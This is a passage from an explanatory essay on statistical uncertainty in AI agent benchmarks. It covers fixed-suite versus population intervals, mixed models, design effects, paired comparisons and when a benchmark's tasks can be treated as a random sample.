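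In simulations with grouped questions, this model was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. The comparison favoured it, however, because the Bayesian analysis started from the same distributions that had generated the data, which guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew the true accuracies from other distributions. The Bayesian intervals still generally had coverage at least as good as that of the usual ones, and often better. All the simulated questions were drawn at random, so the experiments do not test how the intervals perform when questions are selected in some other way.

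### NIST's two accuracies and the mixed model

In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. It explains how to estimate benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, NIST's names for fixed-suite and population accuracy. Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (many kinds of reasoning problem) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages).

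NIST compares three ways of estimating accuracy. The first is the simple average, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions. The second, which NIST calls regression-free, averages the question scores after several trials of each question. The third uses a generalized linear mixed model, which is well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation.

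On GPQA-Diamond, the methods gave similar estimates and differed mainly in the width of their intervals. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average gave intervals that were much too wide, while the regression-free method gave valid and far narrower ones. For generalized accuracy, the simple average gave valid intervals, the regression-free method gave narrower ones by using more trials per question, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. NIST's comparison doesn't include a mixed-model estimate of benchmark accuracy.

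A mixed model describes success probabilities through log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds of 0 correspond to p = 0.5, 1 to p = 0.73 and 2 to p = 0.88. Unlike probabilities, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so adding to them can never give a probability above 1 or below 0. In its simplest standard form, a mixed model for agent j on task i is

log[pᵢⱼ/(1 − pᵢⱼ)] = βⱼ + uᵢ, where uᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ².

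The term βⱼ is the agent's general level. It is a fixed effect, so the analyst estimates a separate number for each agent and does not treat the agents as a sample from a larger population. The term uᵢ is a random effect for how easy the task is. It is positive for easy tasks, negative for hard ones and the same for every agent. The standard deviation σ measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Given pᵢⱼ, the runs are independent successes or failures.

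An agent with β = 0 solves a task with u = 2 about 88% of the time and one with u = −2 about 12% of the time. A stronger agent with β = 1 solves them about 95% and 27% of the time.

To estimate population accuracy, the analyst averages p over the whole normal distribution of u. Setting u = 0 gives only the success probability on a task of average difficulty. If β = 1 and σ = 2, that probability is 73%, but population accuracy is only about 65%, because hard tasks lower the agent's success probability by more than easy tasks raise it.

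A mixed model also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' ratings predicted difficulty poorly, since questions labelled as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level all had nearly the same median difficulty. The questions that are hard for models may differ from those that are hard for people, or the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

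Two parts of BIG-Bench Hard show why an evaluator might separate run variance from task variance. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both the word problems about small tables and the questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, their results varied less from one attempt to the next but more from question to question. Repeating runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic questions, and adding new questions would improve it more for the table problems.

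### The assumptions behind the narrower intervals

According to NIST, the mixed model needs more assumptions than the other methods and gives more precise estimates when it is well specified. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used the same reviews to compare the factual correctness of the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 in two ways, first paper by paper and then with a mixed model. In the paper-by-paper comparison, a difference as large as the one observed would have arisen by chance 4.6% of the time if the reviewers were equally good. The figure fell below 0.1% with the mixed model, which uses every individual review comment and has a fixed effect for each human or AI reviewer and a random effect for each paper. This stronger result depends on treating the comments about one paper as independent once the paper's random effect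 has been taken into account.

In the simple form above, the agents all find the same tasks hard. Moving from one agent to a better one raises the log-odds by the same amount on every task. This may be a poor description of agents that are good at different things, such as one that writes code well and another that is better at using web pages. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use a larger model for agent leaderboards:

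log-odds of success = overall level + task + model + harness + (task × model) + (task × harness) + (model × harness).

All the terms after the overall level are random effects. The first three describe how easy the task is, how capable the language model is and how much the harness helps in general. The task × model term lets a model be unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and the task × harness term does the same for harnesses. The model × harness term covers models that work especially well in a particular harness. Leaderboards seldom repeat the same task with the same model and harness, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate run noise from effects specific to one combination of task, model and harness.

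They found that benchmarks ranked complete agents, including their harnesses, with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, where 1 means that chance has no influence on the ranking. For rankings of the underlying models across different harnesses, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Each benchmark had used only a few harnesses, so an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about new harnesses therefore has to sample harnesses as well as tasks.

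Data from repeated runs can show that a mixed model is too simple. Buran and Čadek's *Benchmarks as Random Variables* models agents' results with an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task. On a mathematics competition and on the agent benchmark Toolathlon, the results varied more than this model allowed, and adding a parameter for the extra variation greatly improved the fit.

The shape of the distribution is harder to check. A normal distribution of log-odds never gives a p of exactly 0 or 1, so it is wrong for the 100-task suite, which has 80 settled tasks. Yet with β = 0 and σ of about 7.8, it gives the same average and run variance as the actual mix. It predicts that 79% of tasks will have the same result on all five runs, compared with 81% for the actual mix, and an evaluator with 100 tasks could not detect that difference.

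Some analysts avoid relying on a single bell curve. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead combines several beta distributions, and its estimates from five runs per task closely followed a reference with 80 runs. A more flexible curve makes the analyst less likely to misjudge the shape of the distribution. It still describes the tasks in the suite, and extending it to other tasks requires the same assumption as before.

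### The random draw that the formulas take for granted

Every formula in this section assumes that the tasks were drawn at random, or close enough to it. None of them can be used to test that assumption, because their inputs are just the recorded successes and failures. Suppose one evaluator draws 100 bugs at random from a register of a million, and another picks 100 bugs that have convenient tests. If the agent's results are the same on both lists, the standard error is the same too.

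Selection can even make the interval narrower. If an agent always solves 20% of the tasks in a population, never solves 60%, and solves the other 20% half the time, its population accuracy is 30%. A benchmark maker avoiding tasks that are too easy or too hard keeps 100 from the last group. All of them have p = 0.5, so the task variance is zero, and five runs of each give a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 for a random sample of 100 tasks. The agent scores about 50% on the selected suite, with an interval of roughly 46% to 54%, which excludes the population accuracy of 30%.

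Intervals can also fail when the tasks are typical of the population but not drawn independently. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from a large pool. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the usual 95% intervals contained the accuracy for the whole pool 99% of the time. When they came from ten templates, with ten versions of each, the intervals contained it 51% of the time. The average width was almost the same in both cases, between 13.4 and 13.8 points, so a reader could not have seen the problem from the published interval.

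A mixed model with a random effect for tasks does not solve this, although it can seem to. For defence testing, where a system may perform better on some days than on others, *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* recommends a similar random effect for days, so that the results can apply beyond the few days of testing. That is reasonable if the test days resemble a random sample of the days on which soldiers will use the system. If the testers only went out in good weather, the model would estimate how much good-weather days differ from one another. The software would still produce an interval, but the interval would not apply to performance in storms.

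Likewise, an analyst who writes that the task effects uᵢ come from a normal distribution is assuming something about how the tasks in the suite relate to other tasks, which is no evidence that anyone drew them at random. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions and can help to find problematic questions. These checks compare the model with results on the listed tasks, so they can't test it on kinds of tasks that the makers left out.

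Hardy and colleagues treat each benchmark's tasks as draws from the process used to construct and grade them. They say that generalizing to more tasks of that kind does not establish that a benchmark represents all real-world uses. Whether even generalizing to similar tasks is justified depends on how the benchmark's makers found and chose their tasks, which an evaluator has to learn from the benchmark's documentation.

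## Why one interval cannot serve both questions

Applying the textbook formula for a proportion to all 500 runs of the 100-task suite gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The correct standard error is 1.0 points for those 100 tasks and 4.6 points for the wider population of tasks. The resulting interval is therefore about twice as wide as it should be for the suite and about half as wide as it should be for the population.

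### Where the factor of two comes from

The textbook formula assumes that all 500 results are independent. But if an agent succeeds on its first run at a randomly drawn task, the task is probably one that it always solves, so its second run will probably succeed too. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the results are between runs of the same task. It is the share of total variance that lies between tasks, which is 0.20/0.25 = 0.8 in the 100-task suite.

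Consider the number of successes in five runs of one randomly drawn task. Each run has a variance of 0.25. There are 20 ordered pairs of different runs, and each pair adds a covariance of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The variance of the total is 5 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.20 = 5.25, but the pooled formula counts only the 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The ratio is 4.2. For R runs per task and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the ratio is

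1 + (R − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. Its square root here is 2.05, and multiplying the pooled standard error by 2.05 gives the correct 4.6 points for the population.

For the fixed suite, the pooled formula instead overstates the standard error, because it uses the total variance where only the run variance belongs. Run variance is a fraction 1 − ρ of the total, so the pooled standard error is too large by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), or 2.24.

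Adding runs per task makes the pooled standard error less accurate for the population but no less accurate for the fixed suite. With 25 runs per task, it is 1.0 point, which is 4.5 times too small for the population and still 2.24 times too large for the fixed suite. With one run per task, the pooled formula is right for the population. It is right for both only if ρ is zero, meaning the agent has the same success probability on every task.

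Even people who know the correct formula can easily make this mistake. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend the pooled standard error for an agent's average accuracy, and a few pages later give the correct variance with separate terms for tasks and runs. They ran most of their agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, and FRAMES, whose questions require information from several documents. The intraclass correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. Even at 0.30, pooling 64 runs per question makes the standard error for the wider population of tasks 4.5 times too small. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot and therefore resamples whole tasks instead of single runs, which is the right procedure for a claim about that population.

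### The two errors in real data

Zhou and colleagues measured both errors in their repeated coding runs. They used 99 of the 100 newest free problems on the website LeetCode, whose own judge marked the programs. Each of the 16 models attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, which gave 15,840 results.

The summary figures exclude two models because of problems with their settings. For the other 14, the pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the fixed set by a median factor of 1.96. At the median intraclass correlation of 0.744, the design effect predicts a factor of 1.99 for new problems. The factor for the fixed set varied more between models, from 1.55 to 4.50. It was largest for Qwen-Turbo, whose results hardly changed from run to run.

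Zhou and colleagues also simulated 1,000 sets of results with a known true accuracy, using success probabilities like those of the model Qwen-Plus. The table shows how often each kind of 95% interval contained each target, along with the interval widths for the 100-task suite and for GPT-4.1, one of the models they tested.

| Interval | Width, 100-task suite | Width, GPT-4.1 | Contained population accuracy | Contained fixed-suite accuracy |
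|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fixed suite | 3.9 points | 4.1 points | 34.7% | 93.6% |
| Pooled | 8.8 points | 8.6 points | 66.6% | 100% |
| For the population | 18.0 points | 18.2 points | 95.6% | 100% |

The widest interval always contained both targets or came close, but a developer who used it to judge whether an agent had changed on the same 99 problems would overlook real changes of several points.

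### What repetition can buy

Zhou and colleagues also asked how far repeated runs can improve a population estimate. Going from one run per task to an unlimited number can reduce the variance by at most a factor of

(task variance + run variance)/task variance,

which equals 1/ρ. In the 100-task suite, this ceiling is 1.25. On the LeetCode problems, the median ceiling was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's ceiling by only 0.05.

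The ceiling can be much higher for agents. In data from Mustahsan and colleagues, GPT-4o with web search solved 6.6% of the hardest GAIA questions, with an intraclass correlation of 0.304. That puts the ceiling at 3.3, so rerunning the questions could narrow the interval by up to 45%.

Repetition can also make sense when new tasks are expensive to build. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

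√[(run variance × cost of a task)/(task variance × cost of a run)].

In the 100-task example, five runs per task are best if a new task costs as much as 100 runs. For the LeetCode data, five are best if a new task costs roughly 73 to 88 times as much as a run, depending on how one averages over the models. A wrong guess about costs reduces precision only slightly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on their benchmark is to measure the run variance, and that two or three runs per problem are enough for a rough estimate.

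Zhou and colleagues used one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than many coding studies use. A higher temperature, or more problems of medium difficulty, would raise the run variance and therefore the ceiling. They say that agents using tools over many turns need separate study. They took every recent problem from one period instead of drawing problems at random, so they call it an idealization to apply their results to a wider population of problems.

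### Comparing two agents

Most people read benchmark scores to find out which agent is better. Suppose an evaluator runs agents A and B on the same N tasks, with R runs per agent on each task. For each task, let d be B's success probability minus A's. B's true lead on the suite is the average of d over the N tasks, and its true lead in the population is the average of d over all tasks in the population.

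If the tasks stay fixed, d is a constant for each task, and only luck in the runs can change the observed lead. The agents' runs are independent, so their variances add up:

variance on the fixed suite = (run variance of A + run variance of B)/(NR).

For the population, the evaluator also has to allow for d varying from task to task:

variance for the population = [variance of d between tasks + (run variance of A + run variance of B)/R]/N.

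Let A be the agent from the 100-task example and B a second agent run on the same tasks. B always solves 6 tasks that A never solves, never solves 2 tasks that A always solves, and has the same success probability as A on each of the other 92. Suppose both agents get their expected scores, 50% for A and 54% for B.

Both agents have a run variance of 0.05. On the fixed suite, the variance of the lead is (0.05 + 0.05)/500 = 0.0002, so the standard error is 1.4 points. The 95% interval for B's four-point lead runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points, so B is ahead on this suite.

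The population interval has to account for how d varies across tasks. The value of d is 1 on six tasks, −1 on two and 0 on the other 92. Its average is 0.04 and the average of its square is 0.08, so its variance is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The variance of the lead is (0.0784 + 0.10/5)/100 = 0.00098, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. The interval is −2.1 to 10.1 points, which includes zero, so the same 1,000 runs do not establish that B is ahead in the population.

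Both verdicts are correct. On each of the eight tasks where the agents really differ, one agent succeeded in all five runs and the other in none. Luck cannot plausibly explain that, so the lead on the fixed suite is real. But those eight tasks are also the only evidence about which agent would win on other tasks. If the population contained equal numbers of tasks favouring A and B, a random eight of them would still split 6–2 or more unevenly 29% of the time, as would eight tosses of a fair coin.

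More runs on the same 100 tasks cannot settle whether one agent leads on the wider population of tasks. Even with unlimited runs, the interval for a four-point lead would extend from −1.5 to 9.5 points. If the agents kept differing on the same share of tasks, the evaluator would need about 240 tasks, with five runs each, for the interval to just exclude zero.

Using the same tasks for both agents makes the interval for the population claim much narrower. If each agent had its own random list of 100 tasks, the interval would run from −8.7 to 16.7 points, because one list might happen to be easier. Anthropic explains in a summary of Miller's paper that a paired test removes the variance in question difficulty that the two models share, and that the gain grows with the correlation between their scores on individual questions. For the fixed suite, this shared difficulty is not part of the variance,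 so pairing doesn't change the standard error.

Pooling A's and B's runs as 1,000 independent results gives an interval for their difference from −2.2 to 10.2 points, which is almost identical to the correct population interval only because two errors happen to cancel with five runs per task. Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same task makes the interval too narrow, and ignoring the pairing makes it too wide. With 25 runs per task, the errors would no longer cancel, and the pooled standard error would be 1.4 points instead of the correct 2.9.

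Repetition helps comparisons more than single scores, because subtracting one agent's results from the other's removes much of the task variance but none of the run variance. Repeated runs can reduce the variance of B's lead over A by a factor of at most (0.0784 + 0.10)/0.0784 = 2.3, compared with 1.25 for A's score alone. Wang found that run variance is usually larger than task variance in comparisons of two language models. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error due to the tasks was about a sixth of that due to the runs. Averaging 36 runs per task would cut the total standard error to about a quarter. Task variance was larger in some cases, such as on the code-reasoning test CRUXEval at a temperature of 0.2.

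### The same split on real leaderboards

Zhou and colleagues ranked their 16 models and compared each with the next. They resampled the problems, using the same resampled list for every model, and then resampled the runs. Of the 15 neighbouring pairs, 12 were unresolved at the 95% level, including both pairs within the top three, whose scores ranged from 84.0% to 86.7%.

That result applies to new problems. For the 99 problems tested, applying the fixed-suite formula above to the published run variances resolves nine of the 15 pairs, one of them barely. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 69.1% and Qwen-Plus 63.6%. The fixed-suite interval for the difference is about 2.4 to 8.5 points, so the pair is resolved for the tested problems but not for new ones.

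Results for the best coding agents are similar. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times each on 100 tasks written by software engineers, giving partial credit for incomplete solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. The margins for reruns on the same tasks were 1.9 and 1.5 points, which combine to √(1.9² + 1.5²) = 2.4, so the 3.6-point lead has a fixed-suite interval of about 1.2 to 6.0. When Vrdoljak and colleagues resampled the tasks, they got an interval from −1.4 to 9.7 and called the two models statistically tied.

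The rerun margins are imprecise because each comes from only five overall scores. Claude Fable 5.1 had the smallest margin, 0.4 points, although its results varied more within tasks than any other model's. Its average standard deviation within a task was 16.9 points, which implies a margin of at least 1.96 × 16.9/√500, or 1.5 points, if runs on different tasks are independent. Wang points out that measuring run variance on each task and averaging gives a more precise estimate.

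### Which interval to use

A leaderboard needs the interval for the wider population of tasks if readers are meant to conclude that one agent is better at coding than another. Vrdoljak and colleagues show such intervals on their leaderboard and use paired tests for claims about rank. Separate error bars for each agent are not enough for those claims, because the uncertainty of a difference depends on how similarly the two agents perform on individual tasks. Some benchmarks, including the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, report only the variation between reruns. This is a valid measure of uncertainty about the listed tasks, although Wang calls the practice incorrect. The mistake is using it to rank agents in general.

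In a regression test, by contrast, a developer reruns the same tasks after changing an agent to see whether anything has stopped working, so the fixed-suite interval is the right one. If B is the new version of A, the developer can be confident that the average has risen. The developer should also look at the two tasks that A always solved and B never solves, because a regression test is meant to find such failures and the average doesn't show them.

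The fixed-suite interval can still be wide when there are few runs. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares two tests of an unchanged agent, run three days apart on the same customer-service tasks. The difference was 0.00 points, with an interval from −6.98 to 7.27. The interval was computed by resampling tasks, but if the agent had not changed, d was zero on every task and all the width came from variation between runs. A developer with the same amount of data could easily miss a five-point drop, and in this case more runs would solve the problem.

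A purchaser who wants an agent for work outside the suite needs the population interval. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example of what can go wrong otherwise. They recorded a leading model's successful clicks and keystrokes on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that always begin from the same state, and replayed them with a script that never looked at the screen. The script scored 71.1%, slightly more than the model's 70.6%. The 71.1% is the script's true accuracy on those fixed tasks, but a script made the same way scored 6.9% on DigiWorld, their own benchmark of phone apps whose data and appearance vary.

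D'Oro and colleagues also simulated what happens on DigiWorld when an evaluator resamples only the runs. Intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time contained it 17% of the time. Resampling the apps' data and appearance as well raised this to 56%, and resampling the kinds of task raised it to 95%. They kept the 15 apps fixed because they had chosen those apps by hand, so even the widest interval applies only to new tasks in those apps.

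Intervals that are too narrow can lead a buyer to the wrong agent. For each app, D'Oro and colleagues multiplied the chance of picking the worse of two models by the difference between them. The total was 9.8% for a buyer who trusted the usual narrow intervals and 6.0% for one who used the wider ones, which left three more apps undecided. This probably overstates the benefit, because the total counts no loss for undecided apps, though the buyer must still choose a model for them. If the interval for B's lead over A runs from −2.1 to 10.1 points, B is still the better bet at the same price, but the evidence is too weak to justify paying much more for it.

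For a safety threshold, the choice of interval depends on what the rule is meant to limit. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any agent that can complete 55% of a certain kind of hacking task, and A scores 50% on a suite of 100. If the promise is about that suite, the interval is 48.0% to 52.0%, and A is below the threshold. If it is about what A could do to computers outside the suite, the interval is 41.0% to 59.0%, and A may already be above it. The upper end matters most because the danger is in underestimating the agent. The same applies to a developer who wants to release B on the grounds that it is no more capable than A. The population interval for the difference between the two agents includes zero, but it also includes a 10-point lead for B.

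## When a suite may be treated as a random sample

Every population interval so far assumes that the tasks were drawn at random. Benchmark makers rarely choose tasks that way, so anyone who uses such an interval needs an argument for generalizing from the benchmark's tasks to others.

The most direct argument starts from how the makers selected the tasks. It has four premises:

- The population is defined, so one can say of any task whether it belongs.
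- A sampling frame covers the population. The frame is the actual list or procedure from which the makers draw tasks, and every member of the population must be able to come out of it.
- Every member had a known inclusion probability greater than zero.
- Apart from those probabilities, selection did not depend on how hard a task is for the agent.

If all four conditions hold, an evaluator can estimate population accuracy without bias, whatever the tasks are like. To compute a standard error, the evaluator also needs to know how likely any two tasks were to enter the sample together. The simple formulas apply when the suite's makers drew tasks one at a time, not in batches.

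Defining the population means specifying other conditions as well as the kind of task. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed for educational tests, requires the tester to state a "universe of generalization", meaning all the conditions over which a score is supposed to hold. *Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (Lago, Castellana and Nemše, 2026) describes the theory as treating people, test items, raters and occasions as separate sources of variation. For an agent, the conditions would include the tasks, the harness and the period in which people will use it. A suite whose tasks are a random sample may still contain only one harness.

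### Three suites

Suppose a software company has 8,000 support tickets in last year's log, and an evaluator picks 100 of them with a random-number generator. The population is last year's tickets, the frame is the log, and each ticket has an inclusion probability of 100/8,000, or 1.25%. Drawing the tickets this way satisfies the premises almost completely. However, requests that staff handled by phone may be missing from the log, and any that are missing have an inclusion probability of zero. Some tickets will also be unusable as tasks, because the old version of the software no longer runs or nobody can write a test for the fix.

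If the evaluator has to draw 130 tickets to get 100 usable ones, and the agent solves half of those, its accuracy on all 130 could be anywhere from 38% (50/130), if it would have failed every unusable ticket, to 62% (80/130), if it would have solved them all. That range is wider than the 18-point interval for chance error in the 100-task example. Drawing more tickets won't narrow the range if the same share turns out to be unusable.

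A second suite might contain every problem that a programming site published between January and March. It is a census of those three months, so each problem had an inclusion probability of 1. The choice of tasks therefore adds no error, and the fixed-suite interval is the right one. But a problem from the following autumn had no chance of inclusion. The LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues used are such a suite.

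For a third suite, 20 engineers each write five tasks that they consider typical of their work. Nobody has a list of the tasks they might have written, so there is no frame and no way to know how likely any particular task was to appear. If the instructions ask for difficult problems, selection depends on difficulty. It may depend on difficulty even without such instructions, because an engineer is more likely to remember a strange bug than a dull one.

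| Premise | Random draw from the ticket log | Every problem from January to March | Tasks written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined population | Last year's tickets | Those three months' problems | Only "whatever these experts would write" |
| Frame covers it | Yes, except for unlogged requests | Yes, but no other period | No frame |
| Known, positive inclusion probability | 1.25% for each ticket | 1 for those months, 0 for all others | Unknown |
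| No other selection by difficulty | Yes, until someone drops unusable tickets | Yes, for those months | Probably not |

Even a perfectly random sample from the log supports a claim only about last year's tickets, while the company wants to know about next year's. The evaluator can use statistics to generalize from the 100 tickets to the 8,000, but generalizing from last year to next year requires knowledge of the company, such as whether it is about to replace its main product. Running the agent on all 8,000 tickets would remove the sampling error but would not show whether next year's tickets will be similar.

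The first step requires little knowledge of how agents behave. In *Average Values of Mean Squares in Factorials*, Cornfield and Tukey (1956) derived variance formulas for experiments that combine several factors, each with a number of levels. They let the average response be any function of the factors and made assumptions only about how the experimenter selected the levels. If tasks are the levels of a factor, the formulas hold for any pattern of success probabilities, provided the tasks were selected in the way the formulas assume.

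### Random and purposive selection

Benchmark makers often try to make a suite representative by matching the mix of programming languages or the average length of real tasks, rather than by drawing tasks at random. Official statisticians once chose samples much like this. In the 1890s the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiaer proposed samples that would be a miniature of the population, according to *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*. In 1926 a commission of the International Statistical Institute still presented random selection and "purposive" selection, the deliberate choice of units that together resemble the whole, as methods that each had advantages and defects.

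Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, argued that random sampling and purposive selection were not equally good ways to choose a sample. One of his main examples was the 1921 Italian census. Officials were about to destroy the original sheets, and the statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose a sample to keep. They kept 29 of the country's 214 districts, selected so that the averages of seven characteristics, including the birth rate, matched the national averages. Those seven averages agreed well enough, but the averages of other characteristics often did not. The distributions agreed even less well, including those of the seven matched characteristics.

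Matching averages works if the quantity of interest rises or falls in a straight line with the matched characteristic. When Neyman plotted average income in the Italian districts against the birth rate, the line was far from straight. The relationship between an agent's accuracy and task length can also be curved. Suppose a population has equal numbers of one-hour, two-hour and three-hour tasks, and an agent solves 90% of the one-hour tasks and 30% of each of the other two groups. Its accuracy across the population is 50%. A suite of only two-hour tasks matches the population's average length, but the agent scores 30% on it.

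Neyman therefore applied the word "representative" to a method of sampling, not to a sample. A method is representative if investigators can use it to compute intervals that miss the true value no more often than stated, whatever the population is like. Random sampling meets this standard. Purposive selection depends on hypotheses that an investigator could check only by studying the population extensively. It may give perfect results, but Neyman would credit those to the investigator's intuition and good luck.

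He also disliked samples of a few large units, and compared the Italian statisticians to a gambler who puts £100 on a single bet instead of making a hundred small ones. For a survey of Polish workers, he advised dividing the country into 113 groups of districts and drawing districts at random within each group. The final sample had 1,621 small districts of about 250 people each.

Neyman allowed for exceptions. Someone who wants to know how one quantity changes with another can gain precision by choosing extreme values. An evaluator studying how success falls as tasks get longer would benefit from including many very short and very long tasks. The average score on such a suite would mean little, but the estimate of how success changes with length could be more precise than one from a random sample of the same size.

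Neyman notes in a footnote that probabilities and standard errors do not apply where there is neither random variation nor random sampling. An agent's runs vary at random, so the fixed-suite interval is legitimate even for a hand-picked list of tasks. The population interval also requires that the tasks be chosen at random, or that something else take the place of a random draw.

### Exchangeability

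That substitute is usually a judgement that the tasks are exchangeable. If the agent attempts each task once, this means that the probability of any pattern of successes and failures depends only on the number of successes, not on which tasks the agent completed. To support a claim about a wider population, the judgement must cover tasks outside the suite as well as those in it.

A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains why this can replace a random draw. If an unlimited supply of tasks is exchangeable, the results behave as if the source had an unknown success rate q and the agent succeeded on each task independently with probability q. The probability of a particular sequence with k successes in n tasks is the average of

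qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over one's uncertainty about q. An evaluator who accepts the judgement can use the ordinary population formulas, with q as the target.

Exchangeability and independence are different properties. Two tasks with success probabilities known to be 0.9 and 0.2 have independent results, but they are not exchangeable, because swapping them changes what one expects of each. Results can also be exchangeable without being independent. Suppose the programming site gives every quarter a theme, and the theme sets the agent's accuracy at 40% in half of the quarters and 60% in the other half. Before any results are seen, the agent has the same 50% chance of success on every problem in the January-to-March suite. But a success on one makes a 60% quarter more likely, which raises the chance of success on the next to 52%.

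Such a small dependence has a large effect on 100 problems. The variance between quarters is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance within a quarter is 0.24 for a single problem. As an estimate of the agent's long-run accuracy of 50%, the score has a standard error of

√(0.01 + 0.24/100) = 11.1 points.

The formula for independent draws gives a standard error of about 5 points. The usual 95% interval would contain 50% a little less than half the time, and adding more problems from the same quarter would never reduce the actual standard error below 10 points. The interval is still correct for that quarter's success rate, but not for other quarters, because their problems are not exchangeable with these as a group, even though each problem taken alone has the same chance of success.

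The case for exchangeability has to rest on knowledge of how the tasks arose. For the January-to-March suite, the case is fairly good if the site published everything it received, kept the same editors and rules all year, and had no themes. An evaluator can test exchangeability by mixing the suite with problems from another period, removing the dates, and asking experienced programmers to sort the problems by period. If the programmers do better than chance, the two sets differ, and the evaluator should find out whether the difference affects how often the agent succeeds.

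Passing the test doesn't prove exchangeability, because the agent may perform differently on problems that people can't tell apart. If its training data included solutions to the January problems but not the October ones, it will do better on the January problems. The judgement therefore applies to one agent at a time, since a suite may be exchangeable with new tasks for an agent trained before the suite was published but not for one trained afterwards.

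A suite cannot be treated as a random sample if a feature that affects success is more common in the suite than in the population. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators. AIME problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's results on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. Filtering tasks by whether earlier agents failed on them would be a more direct reason not to treat the suite as a random sample. An evaluator who knows the relevant feature may still reasonably group the tasks by it, treat the tasks within each group as exchangeable, and weight the groups by their share of the population.

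Treating the expert-written suite as a random sample is hard to justify. It requires assuming that the tasks engineers choose to write up are no harder, tidier or better suited to an agent's tools than the rest of their work.

### Imaginary populations

Someone who cannot name a real population can always invent one by treating the expert-written tasks as a random sample of all the tasks such experts might have written. Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, object to this practice in criminology, where researchers often analyse whatever records they can get as if they had drawn them at random.

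They discuss a study of women in a shelter for victims of domestic violence, some of whom want restraining orders. A researcher could treat these women as the whole population. The percentage who want an order is then a plain fact, useful for planning the shelter's services, and needs no standard error for sampling. The researcher could also treat them as a random sample of the women in all the area's shelters over the past year. That population exists, but the sampling is imaginary, since shelters have different admission policies and family violence varies with the season. Finally, the researcher could treat them as a sample of all the residents that the same social processes might have produced, in which case both the population and the sampling are imaginary.

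Berk and Freedman call the last approach essentially circular because it defines the population as whatever the data would be a random sample of. They add that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary." They don't rule out the approach in principle, but they would require researchers to specify the processes that produced the data and show why those processes would yield the equivalent of a random sample. They doubt that anyone could do this for the shelter.

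The three options also apply to benchmarks. Lago and colleagues took the first when they had language models vote on whether to accept proposed answers. They made 40 evaluation runs, each with one vote on each of 50 cases. Because they selected the cases by hand, they state that the results apply only to those 50 and not to a wider population of tasks. Using the January-to-March suite to support a claim about the site's whole year is the second option, because the year's other problems exist but nobody sampled from them. Miller's hypothetical super-population is the third.

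Assuming a sampling process that never took place can also hide dependence between cases. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who cite people for violations. After a citation, an officer cites the next person with probability 0.50, and otherwise with probability 0.10. For 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 points, while the correct figure is 5.8. In another version, the probability depends on the outcome of a case picked at random from the previous four. The correct standard error rises to 6.2 points, yet the correlation between neighbouring cases is only about 0.12, so a researcher would probably not notice the dependence. A benchmark maker who finds a good bug and then looks for the next one in the same part of the code could create a similar pattern.

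Berk and Freedman doubt that statistical adjustments can reliably correct for such dependence. They recommend probability sampling whenever possible. To find out what would happen if someone repeated a study, they recommend repeating it. For an agent benchmark, that means collecting new tasks and running the agent on them.

### The dispute over word lists

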